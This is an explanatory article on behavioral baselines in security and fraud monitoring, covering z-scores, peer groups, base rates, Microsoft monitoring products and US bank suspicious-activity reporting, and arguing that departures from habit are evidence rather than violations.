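# Behavioral baselines as enforcement targets in automated monitoring

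## What is a behavioral baseline, and when does it become a rule?

A behavioral baseline is a statistical summary of past behavior that a monitoring system compares with new behavior. Banks use baselines to detect unusual payments, employers to detect unusual computer use, and benefit agencies to detect irregular claims. Baselines are usually meant to provide clues, but in some systems a person who departs from one loses access or money, or has to explain the change. Their usual behavior then becomes a standard they must meet. Norm learning, in which an AI system infers rules from the behavior it observes, has a related problem because people's habits and obligations can look alike in the data.

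Suppose an employee normally downloads about 20 files a day from a company's servers. On the day the employee's project moves to a new storage system, a move their manager planned and approved, the employee downloads 200. Within minutes, software locks the account out of the company's documents. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?*, an introduction to software that models how people use a network, gives a similar example in which a user transfers large amounts of sensitive data between clouds during a planned migration. The transfer sets off alarms because the baseline model does not allow for rare but approved work. In the first example, the software also stops the employee from working.

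The baseline is 20 files a day. The deviation is the measured difference between new behavior and the baseline, here a tenfold rise, and it implies no judgment. A flag is the mark a system puts on a deviation that passes a set threshold. A violation is conduct that breaks a rule. The employee committed no violation, because the company had no rule against downloading 200 files and the work required it. The flag was therefore a false positive, a flag on conduct that broke no rule.

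Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, a critique of research on detecting intruders, distinguish deviation from wrongdoing. They call a change in behavior anomalous if it departs from baselined activity by more than a threshold set by the system's user, such as two standard deviations. They write "baseline" where others write "normal", and they decline to define "malicious" because its meaning depends on each site's policy. A military network might treat any peer-to-peer file sharing as malicious, for example, while a university might regard it as ordinary traffic. An analyst can compute a deviation from logs alone, but also needs a rule to establish a violation.

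A baseline becomes an enforcement target when a departure from it brings a restriction, a penalty or a burden of explanation.

### Four standards of comparison

Vendors apply the word "behavioral" to systems that compare a person with quite different things, and the 200 downloads look different under each.

An own-past baseline comes from one person's earlier behavior. IBM gives the example of a user who has only ever logged in to an app during work hours and then logs in at night or on a weekend. That login is unusual by this baseline.

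A peer baseline comes from people or businesses that the operator judges similar. In another of IBM's examples, a marketing user who tries to open customers' credit card records stands out because nobody in marketing is likely to need them. The employee with the 200 files may not stand out if the rest of the project team did the same that day. The result depends heavily on who counts as a peer. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, a guide to the company's Sentinel monitoring product, describes a ranking of each user's 20 closest peers based on shared security groups, mailing lists and similar data, with more weight on smaller groups. Someone who changed teams last week but is still on the old mailing lists could be compared with the wrong colleagues.

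A whole-population baseline compares a person with everyone the system covers, such as all the staff of a company or all the customers of a bank. Two hundred downloads in a morning might be low for an engineering firm, while a law office might see that many only once a year.

A written rule can be enforced without knowing how a user has behaved in the past. Security teams can specify which situations should raise an alert, such as an attempt to reach files beyond a user's permissions. They can also restrict an account to certain days or hours, an option listed in *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalog of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If a company forbids anyone to download more than 100 files a day without approval, an employee who downloads 200 has broken the rule only if they lacked approval, regardless of their usual 20 a day.

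Many products mix these standards. Sentinel has one field for actions that are uncommon for the user, for which Microsoft lists a 10-day baseline, and another for actions that are uncommon among the user's peers, with a 180-day baseline. A task that someone performs every quarter could easily look uncommon against 10 days of history. Sentinel also scores each activity from 0 to 10 for abnormality, based on what it has learned about the user and their peers. An analyst who looks only at that score cannot tell whether the employee departed from their own habits, their colleagues' habits or both, and none of those would amount to breaking a written rule.

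### Denning's claim about misuse

The idea of catching misuse by looking for unusual behavior comes from computer security. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consulting report, started from the premise that security officers could use audit trails, the records a computer keeps of who used what, to establish "normal" ranges for each user, such as what time of day a job starts, how long it runs and which programs and data it uses. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published an intrusion-detection model that used statistical profiles of expected behavior, also drawn from audit records. Denning reasoned that anyone who exploits a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, and concluded, in words that Gates and Taylor quote, that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage."

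In Denning's sentence, an abnormal pattern is evidence of a security violation. The violation is a breach of security whether or not anyone has computed a profile. The sentence does not imply that users have a duty to keep to their profiles, just as a doctor who treats a fever as a sign of infection does not think that patients have a duty to stay at 37 degrees.

Denning assumed that attacks look abnormal. According to Gates and Taylor, many of Denning's successors also assumed the reverse, that abnormal activity is an attack, and built detectors on that assumption even while conceding exceptions when they discussed false alarms. The reverse does not follow. Burglars may enter houses at odd hours, but most people who come home at odd hours live there. Gates and Taylor were criticizing the monitoring of network traffic, and they allow that Denning's own assumption was perhaps correct for the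 single computers of 1987. How often an abnormal act turns out to be wrongful depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases that involve wrongdoing.

Even if the reverse assumption nearly always held, a deviation would only be good evidence of some other wrong. The claim that the employee did wrong by downloading more than usual needs a separate argument, because it moves from a descriptive norm (what people usually do) to a prescriptive norm (what people are expected or required to do).

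A baseline also doesn't inherently reflect what is permitted. Developers let baselines update because of drift, a change in normal behavior over time that makes an old baseline inaccurate. IBM gives the example of a vendor that repeatedly stages the same simulated data breach to show customers how well its software detects threats. Because the breach happens regularly, the software may eventually treat it as normal and stop issuing alerts. For the same reason, the software could miss a theft that is repeated often enough. It also issues an alert for an approved migration that happens only once.

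### What a deviation may be taken to show

An organization that sees the 200 downloads may conclude that somebody else is using the account. James P. Anderson Co. used the term "masquerader" for someone who has obtained another user's identifier and password, and whom the computer therefore cannot tell from the real user. Because the masquerader's activity is added to the owner's, it should show up as use at unusual times or in unusual amounts. In its report, the company described the legitimate user as the resource being "protected" in this kind of surveillance. The baseline here protects the employee, and a fitting response is to check who is using the account. Some access systems do this by asking for extra proof of identity, such as a code, once a user's risk score passes a threshold, and the employee can continue downloading after providing it.

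The organization may instead treat the deviation only as a reason to ask a question. People often have good reasons for unusual behavior, such as sharing data with an unfamiliar recipient because the company has just taken on a new vendor. A call to the manager explains the 200 files. If the call turns up something worse, the company judges how serious it is by its rules on handling data, not by how unusual the behavior was.

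The organization may instead conclude that the employee has done wrong, and sometimes this is true. James P. Anderson Co. used "misfeasance" for the misuse of access by someone who legitimately holds it, and expected it to appear as computer time or data transfers above previously established norms. The company argued that audit trails would become virtually the only way to detect user actions that are "authorized but excessive". "Excessive" could mean more than the job requires, which is a standard even if nobody has written it down, or it could mean only more than this user took last month, which makes the user's own record the standard.

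The same report warned that masquerade and misfeasance may at first be impossible to tell apart. The 200 downloads would fit a thief with a stolen password, an employee about to join a competitor, or a project being moved to a new location. It is easier to tell which conclusion an organization has reached by looking at what explanation it accepts. If it fears a stolen password, proof of identity is enough. If it wants to know why the files moved, the manager's confirmation is enough. The baseline has become a rule only if the organization treats the departure from habit as the offense. Neither answer helps then, because the employee did download ten times the usual number of files.

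An organization can turn a baseline into a rule without anyone believing that employees must stick to their habits. For example, an account lock meant to protect an employee from a thief no longer protects them if it stays on after they have proved who they are.

### From record to penalty

Several steps lie between a download and a penalty. Software logs the download. It then raises an alert, often only after several unusual events, because many tools add points to a user's risk score and notify the security team when the total passes a threshold. A person reviews the alert and looks for context. The organization may restrict what the user can do. Finally, it may impose a sanction (a penalty or show of disapproval for breaching a norm), such as a reprimand or dismissal.

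NIST sets different conditions for monitoring accounts, disabling them, and sanctioning people. One control covers only monitoring accounts for atypical usage, including access at times or from places that do not fit a person's normal pattern, and reporting it to designated staff. Another provides for disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals, meaning people for whom NIST says "reliable evidence" indicates an intention to do harm, or a danger that adversaries will do harm through them. System administrators are to coordinate closely with legal staff and human resource managers before they act. Formal sanctions are for people who fail to comply with established policies, so atypical usage can start an inquiry but is not by itself grounds for a sanction. The organization has to notify designated staff of the reason for any sanction.

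The NIST catalog mentions automatic changes to users' privileges when they work outside "their normal work times" as an example of flexible access control. The phrase could mean a scheduled shift, which is a written rule, or the hours a person tends to keep, which is an own-past baseline. If it means the latter, the system restricts a person's privileges based on the log, without anyone reviewing the decision.

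Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* describes a current product that assigns users a risk level and restricts them accordingly. In the quick setup, activity above the user's usual amount for that day raises the risk score. A user with at least three high-severity sequences of exfiltration (moving data out of the organization) receives the "Elevated" level. At that level, one set of policies can block the sharing of sensitive data and another can block access to Office 365 apps. The baseline of the user's own past activity is only one input, alongside the kinds of activity that the policy treats as risky, so 200 downloads would not necessarily lead to a block. The blocking policies start in a test or report-only mode, so users keep their access until an administrator changes the mode.

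The risk level behind a restriction lasts seven days by default, but it expires early if a reviewer dismisses the alert. Microsoft lets administrators turn off the early expiry, so an employee could remain blocked after a reviewer had looked at the downloads and found nothing wrong.

There is a fair case for restricting first and reviewing later, because someone with a stolen password can copy 200 files in minutes and an analyst may take hours to reach the alert. But this only justifies a short hold, until the company knows who moved the files and why.

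### Signs that a baseline has become a rule

Organizations seldom announce that they now require people to keep to their usual behavior, so observers have to infer the change from how organizations treat people. Three signs indicate the change, some more strongly than others.

The most telling sign that a baseline has become a rule is that the organization cites no independent rule. If the company can point to a data-handling policy that the employee broke, the baseline only helped to find the breach, but if it can say only that the employee normally downloads 20 files, then 20 files is the rule. Suppose a colleague who downloads 200 files every day moves the same project files that afternoon with the same permission. Compared with the colleague's own past, that day is ordinary, so only the first employee loses access, even though both did the same thing. A company could avoid this by writing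 a rule that refers to the baseline, such as requiring staff to give notice before any unusually large transfer. Such a rule might be a nuisance, but employees could read it and comply with it.

A second sign that a baseline has become a rule is that a flag triggers a restriction automatically, without human judgment. This is weak evidence alone, since a request for an extra login code is also automatic and takes the employee only half a minute. Automation is stronger evidence when the consequence is more severe or lasts longer, because a mistake that a reviewer might have caught then does more harm.

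The remaining sign is that the person must justify the change. Ordinary reviews also involve questions, but the organization has to find something wrong before it acts against the employee. When the employee has to justify the change, the restriction stays until they show that nothing was wrong, which can be impossible while a manager is on holiday or an email is missing.

The opening case would have all three if the company told the employee only that the activity was "unusual" and restored access only after a written explanation. The company would then have enforced a limit of 20 files a day that nobody there had set.

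## How is a baseline computed, and how often is a departure from it wrongful?

The figure of 20 files a day is calculated from the employee's log. Somebody has to choose what to count, how far back to look and how large a difference matters, and each choice affects who gets flagged.

### From a log to a z-score

Developers call each thing they track a feature. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design for monitoring sign-ins based on work done at Wells Fargo, uses the time, the device, the application, the login method and whether the attempt succeeded, among other features. Software can detect changes only in its features. If it counts only downloads, it will not detect anything unusual when an employee downloads the usual 20 files and one of them is the plan for an unreleased chip.

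Past cases can guide the choice of which habits to profile. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, studied mobile phone cloning, in which a thief programs a customer's identification numbers into another handset and the customer is billed for the calls. They ran a rule-learning program on each defrauded account separately to find what distinguished the thief's calls from the owner's. It produced 3,630 rules, of which they kept 99. A typical rule was that a call placed at night from the Bronx was probably fraudulent. The rules then determined which habits to profile, so the detector looked for kinds of change that had accompanied fraud before. Such changes are better evidence of fraud than changes in general. Employers seldom have hundreds of confirmed thefts to learn from, and many workplace systems have to measure change of any kind.

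The software then records behavior for a learning period without evaluating it. Fawcett and Provost used the first 30 days of each account. They made sure those days were free of fraud, but they could not guarantee that the days were typical.

From the learning period the software computes a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the daily figures spread around the mean. A z-score expresses a new day's distance from the mean in standard deviations:

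z = (new figure − mean) / standard deviation

In an example from Fawcett and Provost, a customer calls from the Bronx for an average of five minutes a night, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A night with 15 minutes of calls scores (15 − 5) / 2 = 5. If the employee's daily downloads average 20 files with a standard deviation of 4, the 200 files score (200 − 20) / 4 = 45. The same change scores lower for someone whose habits are less steady. A colleague who downloads nothing on nine days out of ten and 200 files on the tenth also averages 20 a day, but with a standard deviation of 60, so the 200 files score only 3.

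Many systems use a rolling window. Each day the software drops the oldest day's data, adds the newest and recomputes the mean and standard deviation. The window might be 30 days, or 14 in an example from Ghantasala and colleagues.

If daily figures followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would flag about 0.13% of ordinary days. In a company of 10,000, that is about 13 flags a day even if nobody did anything wrong. Real daily figures are less regular than a bell curve, and the colleague with the bursts would reach the threshold every tenth day. Fawcett and Provost had the same problem with single calls, which varied so much that any classifier that caught a useful number of thieves also raised far too many false alarms, so they judged whole days of calls instead.

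### Comparing people with their peers

A company can also check whether the employee's colleagues did the same thing that day. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, a review of the field, note that the expected values in a behavior profile may come from an account's own past or from similar accounts. In 2001 they had described peer-group analysis, which uses similar accounts. Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, applied it to real credit card data. For each account, the method finds others that have behaved similarly and assumes that they will continue to do so. It flags an account whose behavior moves sharply away from its group's, but not one whose spending rises in December along with the rest of the group's.

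The method needs good peers, and some accounts have none. Weston and colleagues therefore measure the quality of each peer group to identify the accounts where the method is most likely to work. A company's only archivist or only translator would also lack good peers. Microsoft's Sentinel chooses peers by shared mailing lists, which gives different results from choosing them by past behavior because two people on the same list may do quite different jobs.

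*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate comparison that Google has used since 2018 to detect insiders who misuse their access. When someone opens a document or database table, the software compares facts about that person, such as team, projects and meetings, with facts about the people who have opened it before. A first visit to a file that close collaborators use should get a low anomaly score. This is closer to a peer baseline than to one built from the person's own past. Facade also discards high-scoring events when several people with similar coworkers do similar things at similar times, on the assumption that an attacker can take over one account more easily than many. That filter would probably clear the 200 downloads if the whole project team moved files that morning. It would not help an employee who carried out the migration alone, and it could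 hide a theft by a whole team.

### From several signals to one flag

A single odd measurement rarely deserves an analyst's time. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic. Each is ordinary on its own, but all three on one machine within a day may mean that malicious software is sending data out. Many tools therefore add up the signals for each person or machine to get a risk score.

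Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a set of mostly simulated tests, combines signals as follows:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the new signal)

Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession raise a person's risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above Canale's alert level of 0.7. Risk halves every six hours, so if the second signal comes six hours after the first, the total reaches only 0.625 and no alert follows. Canale also gives less weight to signals that fire often.

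Someone then has to set the threshold for an alarm. Fawcett and Provost chose the one that gave the lowest total cost of errors on their training data, pricing a false alarm at about $5 of an analyst's time and an undetected fraud at 40 cents per minute of stolen calls. On 5,000 test days, the detector's errors cost $5,403, compared with $18,111 for raising no alarms and $6,938 for monitoring only the amount of usage. However, they built the test set so that 20% of the days were fraudulent, a far higher share than most monitoring systems would encounter.

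Security teams more often set thresholds by how many alerts they can read. Canale allows ten false positives a day, and Kantchelian and colleagues aimed for a limit of ten audits a day at a company with over 100,000 employees. This is a reasonable way to divide up work, but the threshold then doesn't reflect how serious the conduct is. If a company halves its security team, it has to raise the threshold and will stop flagging some activity that it flagged last month.

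Bolton and Hand recommend an immediate, expensive investigation of flagged cases with very high scores and closer but inexpensive observation of those with merely high scores. They also warn that statistical analysis alone can rarely establish fraud.

### Two current products

Entra ID Protection is a Microsoft service that looks for suspicious sign-ins to an organization's accounts. As of July 2025, Microsoft lists more than two dozen detections for it, many of which use no baseline. The best-known behavioral detection, "atypical travel", flags two sign-ins from distant places, at least one of which may be unusual for that user. The software first builds a baseline from a new user's sign-ins over 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Someone who signs in twice each working day reaches 10 logins in a week. If a new sales representative spends that week at headquarters, the baseline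 may be a poor guide to where they sign in during their second month.

Another detection, "unfamiliar sign-in properties", has a learning period that lasts at least five days and ends when the software has enough information. A user can go back into learning mode after a long absence. This seems sensible for people returning from parental leave, whose old baseline may be based on a different phone and home.

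The detections differ a good deal in what they compare a user with:

| Detection | Standard of comparison | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sign-in properties | The user's earlier network addresses, locations, devices and browsers | Own past |
| Atypical travel | The user's earlier behavior, ignoring places that others in the organization regularly use | Own past, with an exemption based on the organization |
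| Mass access to sensitive files | The number of files usual for the user, and whether the files may be sensitive | Own past, plus content |
| New country | Places that users in the organization have been active from before | Whole organization |
| Impossible travel | The time needed to get from one place to the other | Physical limit |
| Leaked credentials | Passwords that criminals have published or sold | No baseline |

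None of the six uses a baseline built from the behavior of similar colleagues. An administrator who treats them all as "behavioral" would be mixing strong evidence, such as a password for sale online, with weak evidence, such as the purchase of a new laptop.

Customers without the P2 license receive many of these detections only under the label "additional risk detected", so their administrators cannot tell them apart. Microsoft tells these customers, "We detected something risky, but the details aren't available". A company can therefore ask an employee to explain a sign-in without being able to say what was unusual about it.

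Purview Adaptive Protection, the Microsoft product that restricts users by risk level, bases those levels on frequency and severity as well as departures from a user's own past. In an example from Microsoft, a user downloads ten files from one site in a day, and the policy rates the downloads as high severity. Together they count as one "insight", and the user needs two more insights to reach the Elevated level. The default look-back period is seven days, and administrators can set it from 5 to 30. Meeting the conditions again while at a level extends the user's time there, so a three-week migration could keep someone at Elevated throughout. For users at the two lower levels, the data-sharing policies in the quick setup only record activity. Anything an Elevated user deletes from SharePoint, OneDrive or Exchange is preserved for 120 days.

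### How many flagged people have done wrong

Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 staff are stealing data, and its monitoring system flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. The system would flag 9 thieves and about 100 honest staff.

share of flagged people who are guilty = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a given employee is a thief from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. That is a good reason to look at the employee's activity but not to punish them, since about 11 of every 12 flagged employees are honest.

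If the system caught all ten thieves, the share of flagged people who are guilty would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. If the company had one thief instead of ten, and the original error rates, the share would fall below 1%.

The argument entered computer security through Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million audit records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 can flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 innocent records if two thirds of its alarms are to be genuine. If it flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are genuine, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. Axelsson acknowledged that the incidence figures were assumptions.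 The calculation also suits sudden attacks better than stolen accounts that a system can observe for weeks. Bolton and Hand make the same point about fraud. When 1 record in 1,000 is fraudulent and a method correctly classifies about 99% of both fraudulent and legitimate records, only about 9% of its flags are correct.

Interpreting an error rate also requires knowing what it is a percentage of. If the 1% in the example applies to each person on each working day, the company raises about 100 false flags a day, and an honest employee would average two or three over 250 working days. If the flags fell independently, 92% of honest staff would receive at least one in a year. In practice, they would cluster on people with irregular work, who would get many more. Google's system needs a much lower false positive rate. Kantchelian and colleagues report catching simulated attackers with a daily rate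 below 0.01% per user. For 100,000 people, a rate of 0.01% would produce ten false flags a day, which equals their daily audit budget.

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, gives reasons why such low rates are hard to reach. In Ghantasala and colleagues' summary, attacks are rare, errors are costly and somebody has to explain each alert to the people who run the network. Sommer and Paxson wrote of a "semantic gap" between a detector's results and what they mean in practice. The detector finds that something is abnormal, but the operator needs to know whether it is malicious. More data on the employee's past downloads would make the z-score of 45 more precise, but the score would still not account for the manager's approval.

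### Wrongdoing that becomes normal

A baseline can also miss wrongdoing. Suppose an employee who normally downloads 20 files a day starts to steal files, increasing the daily total by 2% each day. The company uses a 30-day rolling window and a z-score threshold of 3. As the downloads increase, the mean rises, and so does the standard deviation, because steadily growing figures are widely spread. Once the employee has been stealing for more than 30 days, a day with 100 downloads follows a window with a mean of about 75 and a standard deviation of about 13, so z = (100 − 75) / 13, or just under 2, which is below the threshold.

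The score stays at that level as long as the growth continues at the same rate. If the employee's downloads already varied a little from day to day, the smooth increase never raises the score to 3. After about 116 days the employee is taking 200 files a day, ten times the original number, without being flagged. Real activity is less smooth, and a chance busy day during the increase might push the score over the threshold.

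Theft that is already under way during the learning period has a similar effect. If someone copies 200 files every day from their first week, their baseline is 200. Even one day of heavy downloading can distort a baseline. For the employee with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, a day with 100 downloads scores 20. If a single day with 200 downloads enters the 30-day window, the mean rises to 26 and the standard deviation to about 33. A later day with 100 downloads then scores 2.3 and passes unnoticed. Peer baselines have the same weakness, and Weston and colleagues discuss what to do when fraud has contaminated the peer group.

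One remedy is to keep suspicious days out of the baseline. Ghantasala and colleagues quarantine flagged events when they update theirs, and Bolton and Hand mention a proposal to leave out very suspicious scores. This protects the baseline from thieves, but honest people can be flagged repeatedly when their work changes. Suppose the employee gets a promotion and now needs 60 files a day. Each day scores 10 and gets a flag, the software leaves it out of the calculation, and the mean stays at 20. The flags continue until a person reviews them and sets the software to accept the new pattern.

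### When everyone changes at once

Because behavior drifts, a monitoring system's designers must choose how fast its baseline adapts. Bolton and Hand write that a detection system must adapt to changes in behavior, but not so fast that it accepts intrusions as legitimate. A baseline computed over a short window adapts quickly but leaves out quarterly tasks. Including those tasks requires a longer window, and the baseline then takes months to reflect a new job.

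Early 2020 was an extreme case. When offices closed that spring, people who had always signed in from a company network began signing in from home, often at different hours and on different devices. Models that had learned from January's behavior were now wrong about almost everyone. One yes-or-no feature, "signed in from home", shows how they could fail. For someone who had never done so, a 30-day window has a standard deviation of zero, so the first day at home has an infinite score. The second day scores 5.4 and the third 3.7. The fourth scores exactly 3, which is the threshold, and later days score below it. A company of 10,000 would have had about 30,000 flags in three days, all on people following instructions. A fixed baseline, or one that excluded flagged days, would have kept producing them.

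A peer baseline works better after a change of this kind, because the peers change too, but it works less well when only one person's life changes, as with an illness or a divorce.

### Measurements on real logs

Few recent results use real data. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) notes that companies' own records with reliable labels are hard to obtain, so researchers still rely on the synthetic CERT datasets. Kantchelian and colleagues object that the honest employees in the CERT data are much too predictable, because a program generated their behavior by random sampling. A detector may therefore raise fewer false alarms on this data than it would in a real company.

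The main public alternative is a set of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 58 days and about a billion events. It includes the activity of a red team, people who attack a network to test it. Ghantasala and colleagues tried a reduced version of their design on these records and measured the probability that the detector ranks a random red-team login above a random ordinary one, where guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.73, below the 0.76 of simple comparison methods, and they do not claim that it outperforms existing approaches. When limited to ten false positives a day, Canale's systems found red-team activity in the same source only once. In Canale's simulation, where every log and identity record was available, the recommended system found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day.

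Uetz and colleagues report better figures, averaging 0.92 on the same kind of measure across eight datasets from one company network and four test environments. Their method ranks alerts that fixed detection rules have already raised, using features such as severity, variety and rarity. In the company network, six rules produced 15,060 alerts during a week that included a simulated attack. The results are good evidence that combining signals saves analysts' time, but much weaker evidence that departing from one's own habits indicates wrongdoing.

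Google tested Facade on its workforce's real activity, with simulated attacks added. Facade also found several previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks of use, so it can detect more than planted cases. But researchers who plant the attacks also set the base rate, so their results cannot show what share of flagged employees in an ordinary company have done anything wrong.

### The case for cheap flags

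Security teams can accept all of this and still defend the method, because a flag costs little if it only triggers a quick check. At Fawcett and Provost's $5 per false alarm, reviewing the 109 people flagged in the base-rate example costs about $545, or about $60 for each thief found. Most companies would pay far more to stop one data theft. If the check is an extra login code, each of the 100 honest people flagged loses half a minute.

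Software can further reduce the work of checking alerts, but it introduces its own errors. In Canale's simulations, a language model that reviewed alerts dismissed 90% of the false ones, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks it was shown. Canale got better results by limiting in advance which alerts the model could close and sending the highest-risk ones straight to analysts.

The defense works best against stolen passwords. If the account's owner moved 200 files, finding out why takes a conversation with a manager, and the $5 covers only the analyst's time. Fawcett and Provost pointed out that a detector based on high usage would annoy a phone company's best customers, and that a false alarm could cost much more than their fixed figure. The cost rises further if the company restricts people before it checks. Blocking all 109 people for a day would stop nine thieves and keep 100 innocent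 people from working that day.

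## What happens when a bank customer acts out of pattern?

Banks compare a customer's transactions with their past ones to detect both card fraud and money laundering. In card-fraud detection, an odd purchase suggests that somebody else has the card, and the customer can settle the matter by confirming the purchase. In money-laundering control, an odd transaction counts as evidence about the customer. The customer's word settles much less, because a launderer would also say that the money was legitimate.

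According to *Why banks are suddenly closing down customer accounts* (2023), a New York Times investigation, Steven Ferker, who bought a house in New York in late 2016, withdrew $7,000 to $12,000 at a time from a Citi account to pay a contractor who wanted cash. The bank called several times to ask about the withdrawals, and Ferker explained them each time. He mistakenly assumed that the bank was calling "to make sure someone was not stealing my money". Citi then dropped him as a customer in a letter that gave no reason.

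### Errors in card-fraud detection

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) used about 900 million card transactions from BBVA, a large Spanish bank, to measure how often its fraud system was wrong. The existing system scored each transaction on its own attributes, such as the amount and the country, without using the card's history. The researchers gave the system a baseline for each card by adding features from that history, including the card's average purchase, the number of merchants where it had been used and the usual time of day.

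They then compared the two systems on 1.85 million transactions, with both set to catch about 89% of the fraud. The existing system flagged 289,124 legitimate transactions, and only about 12% of its flags were correct. The version with card histories flagged 53,592, and 41% of its flags were correct. However, it missed more of the expensive frauds, so the researchers retuned it to give more weight to large sums. The retuned version flagged 133,254 legitimate transactions, 54% fewer than the bank's system, and about 22% of its flags were correct. Knowing a customer's habits therefore helped a good deal, but the final system still flagged three or four legitimate transactions for each fraudulent one.

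The test was also easier than ordinary banking. Every card in it had been used fraudulently at some point, so about 2.3% of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% in the bank's full records. At that lower rate, a far smaller share of the flags would be correct, even if the system's error rates stayed the same. But the figures describe one bank's system in the 2010s, and newer systems may do considerably better.

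Banks can tolerate so many errors because each one costs them little. Wedge and colleagues valued the existing system's false positives at about €319,000, or €1.10 each. They assumed that half of the blocked purchases would never go through on that card, and counted only the bank's lost fee of 1.75%. A missed fraud cost the bank about €26 on average. At these rates, a bank saves money even if it blocks 23 good purchases to stop one fraud. The €1.10 doesn't include the inconvenience to a customer whose card fails at a hotel desk, though that usually ends when they confirm the purchase.

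### The US rule on suspicious transactions

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the government's online text of section 1020.320 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires banks to send the Treasury a suspicious activity report on certain transactions of $5,000 or more. Banks must report when they have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, or that the customer designed the transaction to evade reporting rules. They must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that falls outside the kinds of activity in which the "particular customer would normally be expected to engage". This last ground applies only if the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

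The words "particular customer" bring something close to a baseline drawn from the customer's own past into the law, but a bank can also base its expectations on other information. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes automated systems that compare an account with its own history or with a peer group. It warns that relying purely on history "can be misleading". Its example is a check-cashing business that deposits large sums of cash, when such businesses normally withdraw cash to pay their customers. If the business had done this for years, the deposits would match its own history, but a comparison with its peers would show that they were very unusual. Examiners also want banks to compare activity with the stated purpose of the account.

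A customer commits no offense by departing from these expectations. The bank must file a report within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. It need not report on this ground if there is a reasonable explanation, but the bank decides what is reasonable, and the rule does not require it to ask the customer.

Recent reforms have not changed this wording, which appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) under an earlier section number and was still in force in August 2026. In April 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives the reports, proposed letting banks focus their anti-money-laundering programs on higher-risk activity (FinCEN, 2026). The proposal leaves out changes to suspicious activity reports, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. A further proposal in November concerns what banks must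 find out about the owners of business customers, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

Guidance has changed more than the rule. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators told banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file a report. A bank can therefore accept a customer's explanation with less paperwork, but the next analyst to see an alert on the same account may not know that a colleague has already looked into it.

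### From a report to a closed account

A single report may have no effect on the customer, who never learns of it and can keep using the account. But multiple reports often lead a bank to drop the customer, according to *Why banks are suddenly closing down customer accounts*, which drew on more than 500 cases and interviews with current and former industry insiders.

Repeated reports can be weak evidence, however. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Many people took this as a requirement to review each reported customer again, a misreading that the answers of October 2025 corrected. For banks that still choose to follow the suggestion, FinCEN's schedule sets a deadline of day 30 for the first report and day 150 for the next. A homeowner who pays a builder in cash for half a year could therefore be reported twice. If the bank misunderstood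 the first payments, the second report repeats the mistake, but a bank that closes accounts based on the number of reports would treat it as new evidence.

US law does not require the closure. In answers published by NCUA (2021), the credit union regulator, officials said that institutions have no duty to end a customer relationship after "any number" of reports. But FFIEC instructs examiners to check whether a bank has procedures for "considering closing accounts" after continuous suspicious activity. American Banker's opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* argues that a report "increasingly serves as a trigger for action". That is one commentator's reading of the regulators, though a cautious compliance officer might well read the examiners' checklist the same way.

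The customers whose cases the New York Times examined had departed from quite different standards:

| What the customer did | Reason the bank gave the newspaper | Likely standard |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew cash repeatedly to pay a contractor | None (Citi declined to comment) | Possibly the customer's own past |
| Deposited a bar's cash in round thousands | Deposits just below the reporting threshold | Fixed pattern, tied to a written rule |
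| Sent equal weekly sums to the organizer of a savings pool | Activity that could be associated with a scam | Fixed pattern |
| Received money from parents in Nigeria | A suspected fraudster among connected transactions | Other people's conduct |
| Had served a prison sentence | A past conviction involving counterfeit money | Criminal record, no baseline |

The bar's case shows how a pattern can be treated as a violation. US law requires a form for cash transactions above $10,000 and forbids "structuring", which means splitting up cash to avoid the form. Bryan Delaney, who owns the bar, said that the staff rounded deposits down to make the accounting easier and that the business had filled out plenty of the forms over the years. Structuring depends on the depositor's purpose, which the amounts alone cannot establish. FinCEN has since stated that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves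 require a report. A baseline built from the bar's own past deposits might even have helped Delaney, because the bar had long deposited its cash on Mondays and Fridays.

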